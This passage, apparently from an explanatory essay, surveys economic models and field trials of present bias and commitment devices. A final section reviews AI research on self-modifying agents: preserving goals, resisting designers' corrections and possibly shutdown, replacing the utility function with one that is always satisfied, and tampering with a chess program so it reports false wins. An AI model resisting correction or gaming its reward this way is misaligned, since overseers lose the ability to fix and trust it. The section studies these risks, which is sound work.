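| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A time-consistent agent writes the report in week 1 and misses only the worst film. The naive agent halves the value of future films, so missing next week's always seems a smaller loss than missing this week's. Each week it expects to write the report the following Saturday, and it writes it only in week 4, when it misses the best film. The sophisticated agent writes the report in week 2. It knows it would put the report off in week 3, so its choice in week 2 is between missing a film worth 5 now and missing one worth 13 later. It goes to the cinema in week 1 because it foresees that it will write the report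 in week 2.

With the coupon, a time-consistent agent waits for the best film. The naive agent plans to do the same, but in week 3 it gives in and takes the 8. The sophisticated agent knows it would take the 8 in week 3, so in week 2 it would compare 5 with half of 8 and take the 5. In week 1 it therefore compares 3 with half of 5 and uses its coupon on the worst film.

Self-knowledge helps with the report because waiting looks worse to an agent who expects to put it off again. But an agent who expects to give in later and use the coupon sees no point in holding out, so self-knowledge hurts there.

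O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from the long-run perspective of an imaginary earlier self that weighs all four weeks equally. This standard favours some selves' preferences over others', but the worst outcomes here are bad by every self's standard. The self that uses the coupon in week 1 gets 3, but a guaranteed seat at the best film would be worth 6.5 to it, and all the later selves would prefer that seat too. Every self of the naive agent would prefer to have written the report in week 1 rather than week 4. The naive agent's choice of the film worth 8 is less clearly a mistake, since the self that makes it in week 3 prefers it to waiting.

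Even a slight present bias can cause large losses. Suppose β is 0.9 and an agent has fifty weeks to do an activity whose cost or reward starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a week. The agent then always values next week's amount at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's. If the activity is a chore, a naive agent puts it off until the last week, when the cost is about 107, while a sophisticated one does it in the second week at a cost of 1.1. If it is a treat, the sophisticated agent takes 1 at once, and the naive one waits until the second-to-last week and gets about 97.

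Probably no one would reason back through fifty weeks to conclude that they should give in today. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspected that a little uncertainty might slow this unravelling, as it does when two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. They also considered whether naive people would learn from experience, but noted that people can know they are too optimistic about their projects in general and still be too optimistic about the current one.

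The lesson about treats also depends on the agent getting only one treat. Suppose three films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and β is again 1/2. With one coupon, the sophisticated agent uses it in the first week. With two coupons, and at most one film a week, it skips the first film and sees the two best. Skipping the first week is a commitment device, because the agent then can't use both coupons before the last film. The naive agent uses its two coupons in the first two weeks.

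Sophisticated agents can even do unpleasant things too early. Suppose someone can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss a sports broadcast that day worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper is worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday, when they have the whole day, so Saturday is best. But with β at 1/2, they know that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. An observer might think this person is unusually conscientious and has no self-control problem.

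Naive people never pay for commitment devices, so researchers who look for time inconsistency in the demand for such devices will miss them. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that their other choices can still reveal the inconsistency. Suppose an agent must do a task once. In week 1 the task costs nothing and brings a later benefit of 1. In week 2 it has an immediate cost of 5 and a later benefit of 8, and in week 3 it costs 1 and brings no benefit. A naive agent with β = 1/2 passes up week 1 because it plans to do the task in week 2. In week 2 the cost of 5 outweighs half of 8, so it waits again and has to do the task in week 3. No time-consistent agent that knew the terms would wait until week 3, however impatient it was.

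### Partial naivety

Most people are probably somewhere between these extremes. They know that they tend to put things off but underestimate how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin later modelled such a partially naive agent as having a bias of β but believing that its future selves will have a weaker bias, β̂. The agent is sophisticated if β̂ equals β and naive if β̂ is 1.

A small misjudgement can have a large effect. In the report example, β is 1/2. If the agent believes its future β will be 0.6, it correctly predicts that it would put the report off in week 3, because 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 is less than 8. It therefore writes the report in week 2, as the sophisticated agent does. If it believes its future β will be 0.65, it wrongly expects to write the report in week 3, because 0.65 × 13 = 8.45 is more than 8. It therefore puts the report off in weeks 2 and 3 and misses the best film, as the fully naive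 agent does.

A belief between these two produces the best result. At 0.62, the agent expects that if it waits, it will put off the report again in week 2 and write it in week 3. Half of 8 is more than 3, so it writes the report in week 1. An agent that is wrong about its own present bias therefore does better in this example than one that is right, and moving its belief closer to the truth can make it either better or worse off.

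### Who saves more

In the three-day problem with 110 units to consume, the naive and sophisticated agents spent the same amounts because satisfaction was logarithmic. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) let satisfaction from consuming c be c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ means the agent is more averse to uneven consumption and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. They found that the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if θ is below 1.

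With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the first day's consumption is as follows.

| θ | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

These differences are tiny, but Groneck and colleagues found that over a lifetime they can be large for plausible values of θ.

The sophisticated agent knows that its next self will spend too large a share of whatever it inherits. This makes saving less attractive, because the next self will waste some of it, but also more urgent, because little will be left for the last day. The two effects cancel at θ = 1. When θ is higher, meaning the agent cares more about even consumption, the second effect is larger and the sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one. Surprisingly, the shape of the discount weights causes the problem but has no influence on which agent saves more. The same rule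 would hold even for an agent biased towards the future.

A campaign to make people aware of their bias would therefore raise saving only if θ is above 1. This rule holds only if each self spends the same share of its wealth regardless of how much it inherits. It fails when people have risky wages or can't borrow freely, and most people face both conditions.

### Bounds for any task

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study how badly an agent might do at tasks in general, which an example with a handful of films can't show. They represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent has to get from the start to the finish, and no route leads back to a point it has already left. At every point, the agent multiplies the cost of its next step by b and leaves all later costs unchanged. This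 is the β–δ model with δ = 1 and b = 1/β.

A sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times that of the lowest-cost route, regardless of the network's size. The proof works backward from the finish, assuming that the bound holds at every later point. The agent could take the first step of the lowest-cost route. That step would feel b times as costly as it is, and the rest of its journey would cost at most b times the minimum from there, so the total would feel like at most b times the cost of the lowest-cost route. The agent chooses an option that feels no worse than this, and a route's true cost is never more than it feels.

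A naive agent has no such protection, and its cost can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as it did with the fifty-week chore. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered agents that are wrong about their own bias. With costs, overestimating the bias is safer than underestimating it. An agent that believes b is some larger number b′ has a cost of at most b′ times the minimum, while an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive agent.

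When steps bring rewards instead of costs, the ranking reverses and the naive agent has the better worst case. It always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, because each step reduces the best total still available by at most b times what the agent collects there. A sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small fraction. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that removing a small, well-chosen share of the steps in advance greatly reduces this loss. All these results are for worst cases, so they don't measure how much either agent loses on an ordinary task.

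The network model also showed that a sophisticated agent may accept a job for one fee and refuse it for a higher one. Suppose b is 2. The job's first stage costs 8 today, and its second stage costs 8 if done tomorrow or 14 if done the day after. The agent gets the fee after finishing the job.

If the fee is 26, the agent would give up on the last day, when the remaining work would feel like 28. Tomorrow's self knows this and does the second stage straight away, because the work feels like 16, which is less than the fee. The whole job then feels like 16 + 8 = 24 to today's self, so it accepts. If the fee is 29, the last day's self would finish the job. Tomorrow's self would therefore leave the second stage until then, because waiting makes it feel like 14 instead of 16. The whole job now feels like 16 + 14 = 30 to today's self, so it refuses. The larger fee makes it credible that the agent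 would finish on the last day, and the agent would be better off with an earlier deadline that ruled out this delay.

### Conflict within a single moment

In all these models, each self is single-minded. The self that goes to the cinema instead of writing its report doesn't struggle with the decision. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler thought Strotz had therefore left out self-control.

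They also thought he hadn't explained why binding oneself is rational. Suppose a man shopping at three o'clock prefers fish to meat, but knows he will prefer meat at dinner. It isn't obvious that he should buy fish. But if he were going to a restaurant where the smells always made him order too much, it would make sense to order early by telephone, because in that case he regards his earlier preference as the right one.

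Shefrin and Thaler model a person as a planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls what the person consumes in its period and cares only about that consumption. Without the planner, the first doer would borrow against the person's lifetime income and spend it all. The planner cares about every period but can influence consumption only through the doers. It can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or make the doers feel guilty about spending. Guilt leaves a doer free to respond to circumstances but makes its consumption less enjoyable. The planner increases guilt until the loss to the present doer equals the gain to the later ones.

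Shefrin and Thaler took this structure from the economics of firms. A bank's owner may judge loan applicants well by interviewing them, but tell an employee to rely on a scoring formula, because the employee doesn't keep the profits and may be careless. They observed that people manage themselves with a similar mix of rules, monitoring and incentives. The comparison is useful, but they built the conflict of interest into the model by making the doers completely selfish, whereas Strotz's selves care about one another.

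As evidence for their model, Shefrin and Thaler pointed to students who turned down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, although they could have put the money in a savings account for a certain profit. Some people also borrowed against their own savings, at a higher rate than the savings earned. Shefrin and Thaler explained both by rules against borrowing or drawing on savings. But the secured loans aren't clear evidence for their model over one of successive selves. A sophisticated present-biased agent might also prefer such a loan to a withdrawal, because the bank will make its later selves repay it.

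In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) argues that the evidence of the past three decades supports the planner-doer model. He links it to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and objects that the game between selves requires people to deliberate quickly and without effort. Shefrin is defending his own model, but the objection counts against results that depend on long chains of backward induction.

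### Temptation and menus

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed a model in which an agent is tempted but its preferences never change. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, compare it with Strotz's. They begin with an agent's choices between menus, meaning the sets of options it will have later, and make no assumptions about what it expects to do. In the temptation model, which they had introduced in 2001, each option x has a considered value u(x) and a pull v(x), and

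value of a menu = (highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu)

The agent picks the option with the highest u + v. If another option is the most tempting, resisting it lowers the agent's utility by the difference in temptation between the two.

The agent in the earlier example will choose on Tuesday between 16 units at once and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10. If the 16 has a pull of 1.5 and the 30 has none, waiting scores 10 and taking the 16 scores 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, so the agent waits. But the menu is worth only 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, because resisting the 16 is unpleasant. On Monday the agent would therefore give up as much as 1.5 units to have the 16 cancelled, although it wasn't going to take it.

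A sophisticated agent in Strotz's model always values a menu of two options exactly as much as one of them alone, because it knows which one it will choose. If the menu offers 16 sooner or 30 later, the agent values it the same as the 30 alone if it knows it will wait, and the same as the 16 alone if it knows it won't. In the temptation model, the menu's value can lie between the values of the two options.

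To tell the models apart, an experimenter could look for people who pay to remove options they would reliably leave alone. The behavior must be reliable because an agent of Strotz's kind that thought it had a one-in-four chance of taking the 16 would value the menu at 9.5, and would also pay to remove the temptation.

No comparable test could rule out temptation in favour of successive selves, because Gul and Pesendorfer proved that temptation preferences can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory. For example, if the pull of the 16 is 5, the temptation agent takes it, since 8 + 5 is more than 10. The menu is then worth 13 − 5 = 8 to that agent, the same as to a sophisticated agent that expects to give in.

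The two accounts of those choices still disagree about whether cancelling the 16 benefits the agent. If the agent is a series of successive selves, cancelling helps Monday's self and harms Tuesday's. On Gul and Pesendorfer's interpretation, the agent is better off on both days, because even on Tuesday it would rather not have the 16 available, and takes it only because resisting would take too much self-control. An experimenter can't settle this by offering on Tuesday to take the 16 away, because once the 16 is available, agreeing to give it up is a way of resisting it, and the agent would refuse on either account.

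## 2002–2026: How well people predict and bind their future selves

To apply models of present bias to real people, researchers need to know how large the bias is and how much of it people foresee. For a long time they tried to find out by asking people to choose between sums of money on different dates. They counted someone as present-biased if a delay mattered more to that person when it began immediately than when it began later.

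### Money and tedious work

A person who answers this way may doubt that the experimenter will pay later, and a preference for certainty can look like a bias towards the present. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred a guaranteed payment now to a later one that had an 80 per cent chance of arriving. When the chances were 50 per cent for the sooner payment and 40 per cent for the later one, people looked more patient, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the sooner one.

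When experimenters made later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones, time inconsistency almost disappeared on average. But we can learn little from this about the β–δ model, because the model is about when people consume, and someone who receives money today may spend it next month.

Augenblick and colleagues therefore studied tedious work, which people cannot borrow or save as they can money. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks to transcribe blurry Greek letters and clear rows in a game of Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates, including one at which each task done in week 2 saved them half a task in week 3. In week 2 they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers, and a random draw determined which answer they had to carry out. Everyone who completed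 the study got $100 at the end, so how they divided the tasks did not affect their pay.

The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead, and 24.1 when week 2 arrived. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 from these choices. When most of the same people divided cash between dates, the estimate was 0.97. A person's bias about money hardly predicted their bias about work. Just over half of the participants were present-biased about work, but 29 per cent took on more when the day came than they had planned.

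Later research supports the finding that present bias is weaker for money than for other rewards. Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025) combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.75 for other rewards, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.86. The bias was weaker for work than for things people consume.

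These averages imply less present bias than the examples in most theoretical papers. With β at 0.75 and no other impatience, a person abandons a plan to wait only if the later benefit is less than a third larger than the immediate one. This person would wait in the choice between 16 now and 30 tomorrow.

The usual experiments may also understate present bias. In the Berkeley study, each choice a participant made in week 2 had only a 9 per cent chance of counting, so the immediate work was never certain. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide roughly thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. The workers were far more present-biased when they knew their choice would take effect.

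### What people expect of themselves

Measuring self-knowledge requires comparing what people predict they will choose with what they then choose. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) did this with 100 participants over seven weeks in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. The participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their own later choices. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was at any later date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83.

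The participants barely foresaw this. An earlier abstract of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction* estimated that they understood between 9 and 18 per cent of their present bias. On that estimate, someone whose β is 0.83 expects it to be about 0.97 or 0.98, so most people are much closer to the naive agent than to the sophisticated one. The participants had repeated chances to notice their bias, since they made the same kind of choice each week.

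Augenblick and Rabin also found some projection bias, the tendency to assume that one will feel later as one feels now. This bias can make people's forecasts wrong even if they know their β exactly.

### Locks, deposits and penalties

Someone who foresees their bias should sometimes accept a restriction whose only benefit is to bind their future self. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that 37 of 51 business students set themselves binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, though the students didn't always choose the best dates.

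In week 4, participants in the Berkeley experiment got a similar offer to choose whether the answers they gave ahead of time or the ones they gave on the day would probably count. When both options were free, 47 of the 80 chose to bind themselves. In week 2 these people had cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others, so the demand for commitment came mostly from people who had a tendency to restrain. But when Augenblick and colleagues added 25 cents to one of the options, about nine in ten participants chose that option, whichever it was. The demand therefore looks very weak, although there wasn't much to protect, since 3.6 tasks take only about three minutes.

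The stakes were higher at the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. The bank then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that locked their deposits until a date or a total of their choice. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, and 202 people, or 28 per cent, opened one. Nearly half of them were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta. (The lock had a weakness. A client who had promised to reach a certain total could borrow the missing money from a friend for five minutes and withdraw everything.)

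After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. This was about four-fifths of their starting balance, but the estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. Clients assigned to the offer were more likely than this group to have increased their savings, but the difference in average gains could have been due to chance. Half of the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

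A locked account protects savings from relatives as well as from the saver's future self, so it is also unclear which the clients were guarding against. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account, while men showed no clear difference. The result for women fits the idea of binding a future self, but the survey questions were about hypothetical sums of money.

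Family pressure on savings does less to explain why someone would sign a contract to stop smoking. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial in which the same bank approached 2,000 smokers in the street. It offered 781 of them an account where they could deposit their own money for six months before taking a urine test. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Eighty-three people (11 per cent) signed, and by the end the average client had deposited about $11, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

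Two-thirds of the smokers who signed the contract failed the six-month test. But in a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Their pass rate was more than a third higher than the control group's. Giné and colleagues concluded that the contract had helped people stop smoking for good.

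Signing the contract can't explain the whole difference between the smokers who were offered it and the control group. In the largest wave of the trial, 11.5 per cent of those offered the contract passed the later test, against 8.5 per cent of the control group, counting everyone who wasn't tested as a smoker. Only 49 of the 515 people offered the contract signed it, and 9 of those passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit without signing, they account for less than 2 of the 3 percentage points. The rest must come from people who turned the contract down, or from chance. Giné and colleagues mention that the offer alone may have made quitting seem more attainable.

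In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) provide stronger evidence that some people understand what they are doing when they bind their future selves. They ran a data-entry office in the Indian city of Mysore for 13 months and paid workers 0.03 rupees for each accurate field. On randomly chosen days, a worker could set a target. Reaching it earned nothing extra, but falling short halved the rate for the whole day. A worker who set a target of 5,000 fields and entered 4,900 would earn 73.5 rupees for them instead of 147.

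When they had the option, the 102 workers in the main sample set a target 36 per cent of the time. Output rose by 6 per cent among those who did, about as much as an 18 per cent higher piece rate would have raised it.

Kaur and colleagues also varied the day workers received their weekly pay. Output was 8 per cent higher on payday than at the start of the pay week. Exponential discounting could explain this only if workers discounted the future by 4 per cent a day, or more than a million per cent a year. The β–δ model doesn't fit well either, since it predicts a jump on payday itself. Output instead rose steadily as payday approached, a pattern that hyperbolic weights fit better.

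Workers whose output depended most on payday were also more likely than others to set targets, and the gap grew with experience, reaching 20 percentage points after two months. By then, workers who set targets out of confusion or to please the employer would have had plenty of time to learn that targets could cost them money.

One result went against the theory, which predicts that hyperbolic discounters will want stricter targets the evening before work than in the morning. Workers instead set them about equally often at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest this was because workers didn't yet know in the evening how slow the network or their commute would be. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, though it resembles Strotz's view that uncertainty makes people reluctant to bind themselves.

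### Penalties that are too small

Binding can also leave people worse off. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines, some of whom were randomly offered a savings account with fixed weekly instalments. Clients chose their own goal and penalty. The bank closed the account and charged the penalty if a client fell three deposits behind, as John explained in a post under the name Hofmann.

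Fifty-five per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. Average bank savings still rose a lot among people offered the product, so a bank that looked only at the average would have called it a success. John suspects that many clients chose penalties too low to overcome their bias.

Partial naivety predicts this mistake. Suppose making a deposit lowers your satisfaction by 10 units on the day and raises it by 14 later, and your β is 0.6. On the day, the benefit feels like 8.4, so you skip the deposit. A later penalty P for skipping would make you deposit only if P were about 2.7 or more, because 0.6 × (14 + P) must be at least 10.

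You might fall ill or lose your job and have to pay the penalty anyway, so you choose the smallest one that you expect to work. Its size depends on what you think your β will be.

| What you think your β will be | Penalty you choose | What you do on the day | Overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 2.7 | Make the deposit | +4 |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | Skip it and pay the penalty | −1.4 |
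| 0.7 | 0.3 | Skip it and pay the penalty | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | None | Skip it | 0 |

Someone who is badly mistaken about themselves sees no need for a contract and loses only the benefit a deposit would have brought, while someone who is nearly right pays for a contract that doesn't work. In this example, the loss from the failed contract grows as the person's belief approaches the truth, until the penalty is large enough to make the contract work.

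The smokers' deposits follow a similar pattern. Everyone who failed the six-month test had opened the account with the minimum of 50 pesos. They made only 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, so they had less to lose by failing. But the smokers chose how much to deposit, and those least determined to quit may have deposited less for that reason.

### Who says yes to a contract

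People may accept a commitment contract because they don't understand its value or don't want to refuse, although economists often treat buying a commitment device as a sign of sophistication. The bank in the Philippines sent marketers to people's homes, and half of those who opened a locked account never used it again. When the offer of the smoking contract included weekly visits from a deposit collector, 11.9 per cent of people signed, compared with 4.3 per cent when it didn't. The visits saved people a trip to the bank, but Giné and colleagues thought they might also have created social pressure.

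For *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members of a gym contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Hardly anyone can have a self-control problem in both directions, so much of the demand for these contracts must come from error or a wish to please the researchers.

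How present-biased people were also had little to do with whether they accepted the contracts. When Carrera and colleagues gave some members information that made them more aware of their bias, those members wanted the contracts less, perhaps because they then expected to miss the target and pay the penalty.

The contracts did make people exercise more, so a commitment device can change behaviour even if people accept it for poor reasons. But the share of people who accept one is a bad estimate of how many foresee their own bias. The daily choices in Mysore are better evidence, because the workers had time to learn and their choices matched a separate measure of their impatience.

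J-PAL (2021), a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve trials of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no design seems to suit everybody. A contract strict enough for a very present-biased client may be needlessly risky for a less biased one, and clients are poor judges of how biased they are.

### Predicting a change of values

In all these trials, people broadly kept the same aims. The smokers who signed wanted to quit, and a craving got in the way. Parfit's young Russian, who expected to lose his socialist ideals, instead needed to predict what he would care about in twenty years.

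In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

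The main comparison depends on memory. If forty-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at thirty, thirty-year-olds who expect little change may be right. To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same people for ten years and compare how much they expected to change with how much they did.

Asking people to describe their future selves trait by trait also creates a statistical problem. Suppose your interest in politics is equally likely to rise or fall by one point on a scale. Your best guess for your future score is today's score, so you appear to predict no change even though you know you will change by one point. Asking people how much they expect to change overall, in whatever direction, avoids this problem.

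So people may underestimate their future change less than the headline result implies. If they do underestimate it, they have little reason to protect their present values, unlike the Russian, who was unusual in expecting to change at all. A naive agent likewise has no reason to buy a commitment device.

People who pledge to give away part of their income for decades come closest to his situation. In 2018 Joey Savoie, a charity founder, looked at 38 people he knew who, five years earlier, had been devoting at least a tenth of their time or money to doing good. By his count, only about half still were. But the sample included only people he knew, and he judged for himself who had dropped out. It was also too small to estimate the dropout rate reliably or to determine whether a formal pledge makes any difference.

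In larger pledge organisations, members who lose interest also tend to stop answering surveys, so a member who falls silent may have stopped giving or may only have stopped reporting it. Someone who has stopped giving may have new values, may have lost their job, or may be tempted each year to put off giving until the next. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to ask people regularly what they think they ought to give, as well as what they gave.

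People who choose to pledge probably differ from others in how firmly they hold their values. A fair test would offer the pledge at random and follow everyone for decades, including those who refused. The trials of savings and smoking contracts used random offers but measured results after about a year, which is long enough for a habit to form but short for a change of ideals.

Those trials also relied on a bank or an employer to enforce the contract, and success meant that the earlier self got what it wanted. A few of the results suggest what the later self thought once it was free to choose. At the bank in the Philippines, 110 of the date-locked accounts matured within the year, and clients left the money locked up in 109 of them. Some of these clients had probably forgotten a tiny balance, but others had saved as much as 10,000 pesos and locked it away again even though a time deposit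 would have paid more interest.

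## 2008–2026: Artificial agents that could rewrite their own goals

A person who wants to hold a later self to a plan needs outside help, firm resolve or a good habit. A computer program that could edit its own code could do this more directly, by setting its later self's goals. It could also change its goals by accident or in exchange for payment.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to preserve its goals. When an agent changes itself, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A better algorithm would help a chess program in every later game, but a subtle change to its goals could make every later game go badly by its current standard. If an arsonist persuaded an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them, the agent would then work against its original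 goal.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that an agent that aims to play good chess should resist changing that aim if the change would mean playing less chess. It should resist even a harmless-looking addition to its goals. In an example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists people who want it to play checkers as well, because that would take time away from chess. MacIntosh had argued much the same about people. In both arguments, the agent protects its goals because a later self that shares them is useful to it, so neither argument needs to assume an instinct for self-preservation.

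In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro describes three exceptions. First, an agent's goals might be about the goals themselves. An agent that wants its stored utility function (the formula by which it scores outcomes) to read zero for as long as possible will overwrite the formula. Second, the formula might take up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts it doesn't expect to need. Third, an agent might give itself a real desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and let others see that it has made this change. Omohundro credits the third case to Carl Shulman.

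An agent that can rewrite its goals can avoid the difficulty that Kavka saw in deterrence by giving itself a desire to retaliate, so that it has a reason to strike back when the time comes. It could win the money in the toxin puzzle the same way, by making itself want to drink the toxin, unless the billionaire ruled this out along with hypnosis.

Omohundro considered these odd cases. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take the last one more seriously, and suggest that an agent might change its utility function to cooperate, bargain, make promises or threats, and resist blackmail. They think agents in a highly competitive environment might end up with nearly the same utility function, the one that best influences other agents. Each change would serve the agent's goals at the time, but it is hard to say how much of the original goals would be left after many changes.

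In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) turned Omohundro's argument into a proof. At each step, Hibbard's agent chooses an action and the rule it will use to make its next choice. If switching to another rule were strictly better than keeping the present one, the other rule would have to make a better choice after at least one possible next observation. But the present rule is defined as the one that makes the best choice in every situation, so switching can't be strictly better.

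The proof assumes that the agent changes its rule only for a strict gain, that it discounts exponentially at a constant rate, and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. The last assumption excludes the desire for revenge, which deters others only if they can see it. Exponential discounting excludes every agent whose preferences would reverse as time passes, so Hibbard's agent would disagree with its later selves only if it changed its own rule.

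### Three ways to value a changed future

Hibbard also assumed that the agent foresees what a changed self would do and judges those actions by its present goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked how an agent would behave if one or both of these assumptions were false. In their model, the agent acts on the world at each step and also picks the utility function it will have at the next step. They measure its performance by the utility function it started with.

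Their main example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to win games. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

Suppose the agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and earns an average of 0.5 per step for playing well. Playing well forever is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. After the change, the agent would value all moves equally, so suppose it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard. It can still make one good move as it types the command.

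| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goals it will have then | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| By its present goals, ignoring the effect of the change on its play | 5 | 5 | Either |
| By its present goals, foreseeing the effect on its play | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues call the first agent hedonistic. They prove that, whatever its original goal, an optimal choice for such an agent is to replace that goal with the one that is always satisfied. This gives it a score of 10, the highest possible in the model. It might then not care whether anyone shut it down, or it might care only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The hedonistic agent applies Pettigrew's weighted average with all the weight on the later self, a weighting that favours the blissful treatment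 over either job.

The second agent is ignorant, meaning that it predicts its future moves as if it would keep choosing them the way it does now. Everitt and colleagues prove that two plans that differ only in a self-modification have exactly the same value to this agent. It is therefore indifferent to typing the command and may damage itself by accident. They think designers are likely to build such agents if they treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

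The third agent, which Everitt and colleagues call realistic, predicts that it would win fewer games after the change and leaves its goal alone. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose as well as the first one would have, judged by the original utility function. A successor that would act worse in some situation it might meet has a lower value than one that wouldn't, so the first policy doesn't pick it, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice of successor. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster, because that doesn't harm its goals. Hibbard had shown that an agent can be optimal without ever changing itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that all optimal realistic agents make only harmless changes, even if they break ties at random.

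The theorem doesn't rule out other ways for the agent to cheat. It might keep its utility function but tamper with the chess program, so that the program reports a win whatever happens on the board. Omohundro similarly pointed out that a robot whose goal is to increase its stored count of games won could raise the count without winning any games.

The ignorant agent resembles a naive one because it forecasts its later behaviour from its present preferences. Neither would give up anything to prevent a change in its goals. The realistic agent forecasts correctly, as a sophisticated one does. But a sophisticated agent can only foresee its later selves, not choose them. For example, O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema-goer used the coupon on the worst film because he expected to give in later. A realistic agent chooses its later self along with its next action, so foresight can't hurt it by making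 it plan around a successor that disagrees with it.

### Mistakes that last

Everitt and colleagues identify a drawback of this stability. If the designers made a mistake in the initial utility function and want to correct it, the agent will resist, just as the chess robot would resist people who wanted it to play checkers. The theorem doesn't prove this, because the model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but it follows from the same reasoning.

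Two related problems arise without outside interference. Some researchers want agents to learn what people value and adjust their goals accordingly. If learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning and keep the goals it has. It may also remove the part of its program that makes it occasionally try unpromising actions, although it needs those trials to discover that its picture of the world is wrong. The young Russian's document had the same weakness, since it would have protected his ideals equally well if they had been foolish.

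Realistic agents are also perfect optimisers, unlike any real agent. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by a small amount ε. They found that its performance may get exponentially worse if it can modify itself.

The derivation is short. Suppose the agent chooses a successor that will lose an amount δ at step t. At the first step, with a discount factor of γ, that loss counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent may overlook any loss worth up to ε to it at the time, so it may overlook a later loss of

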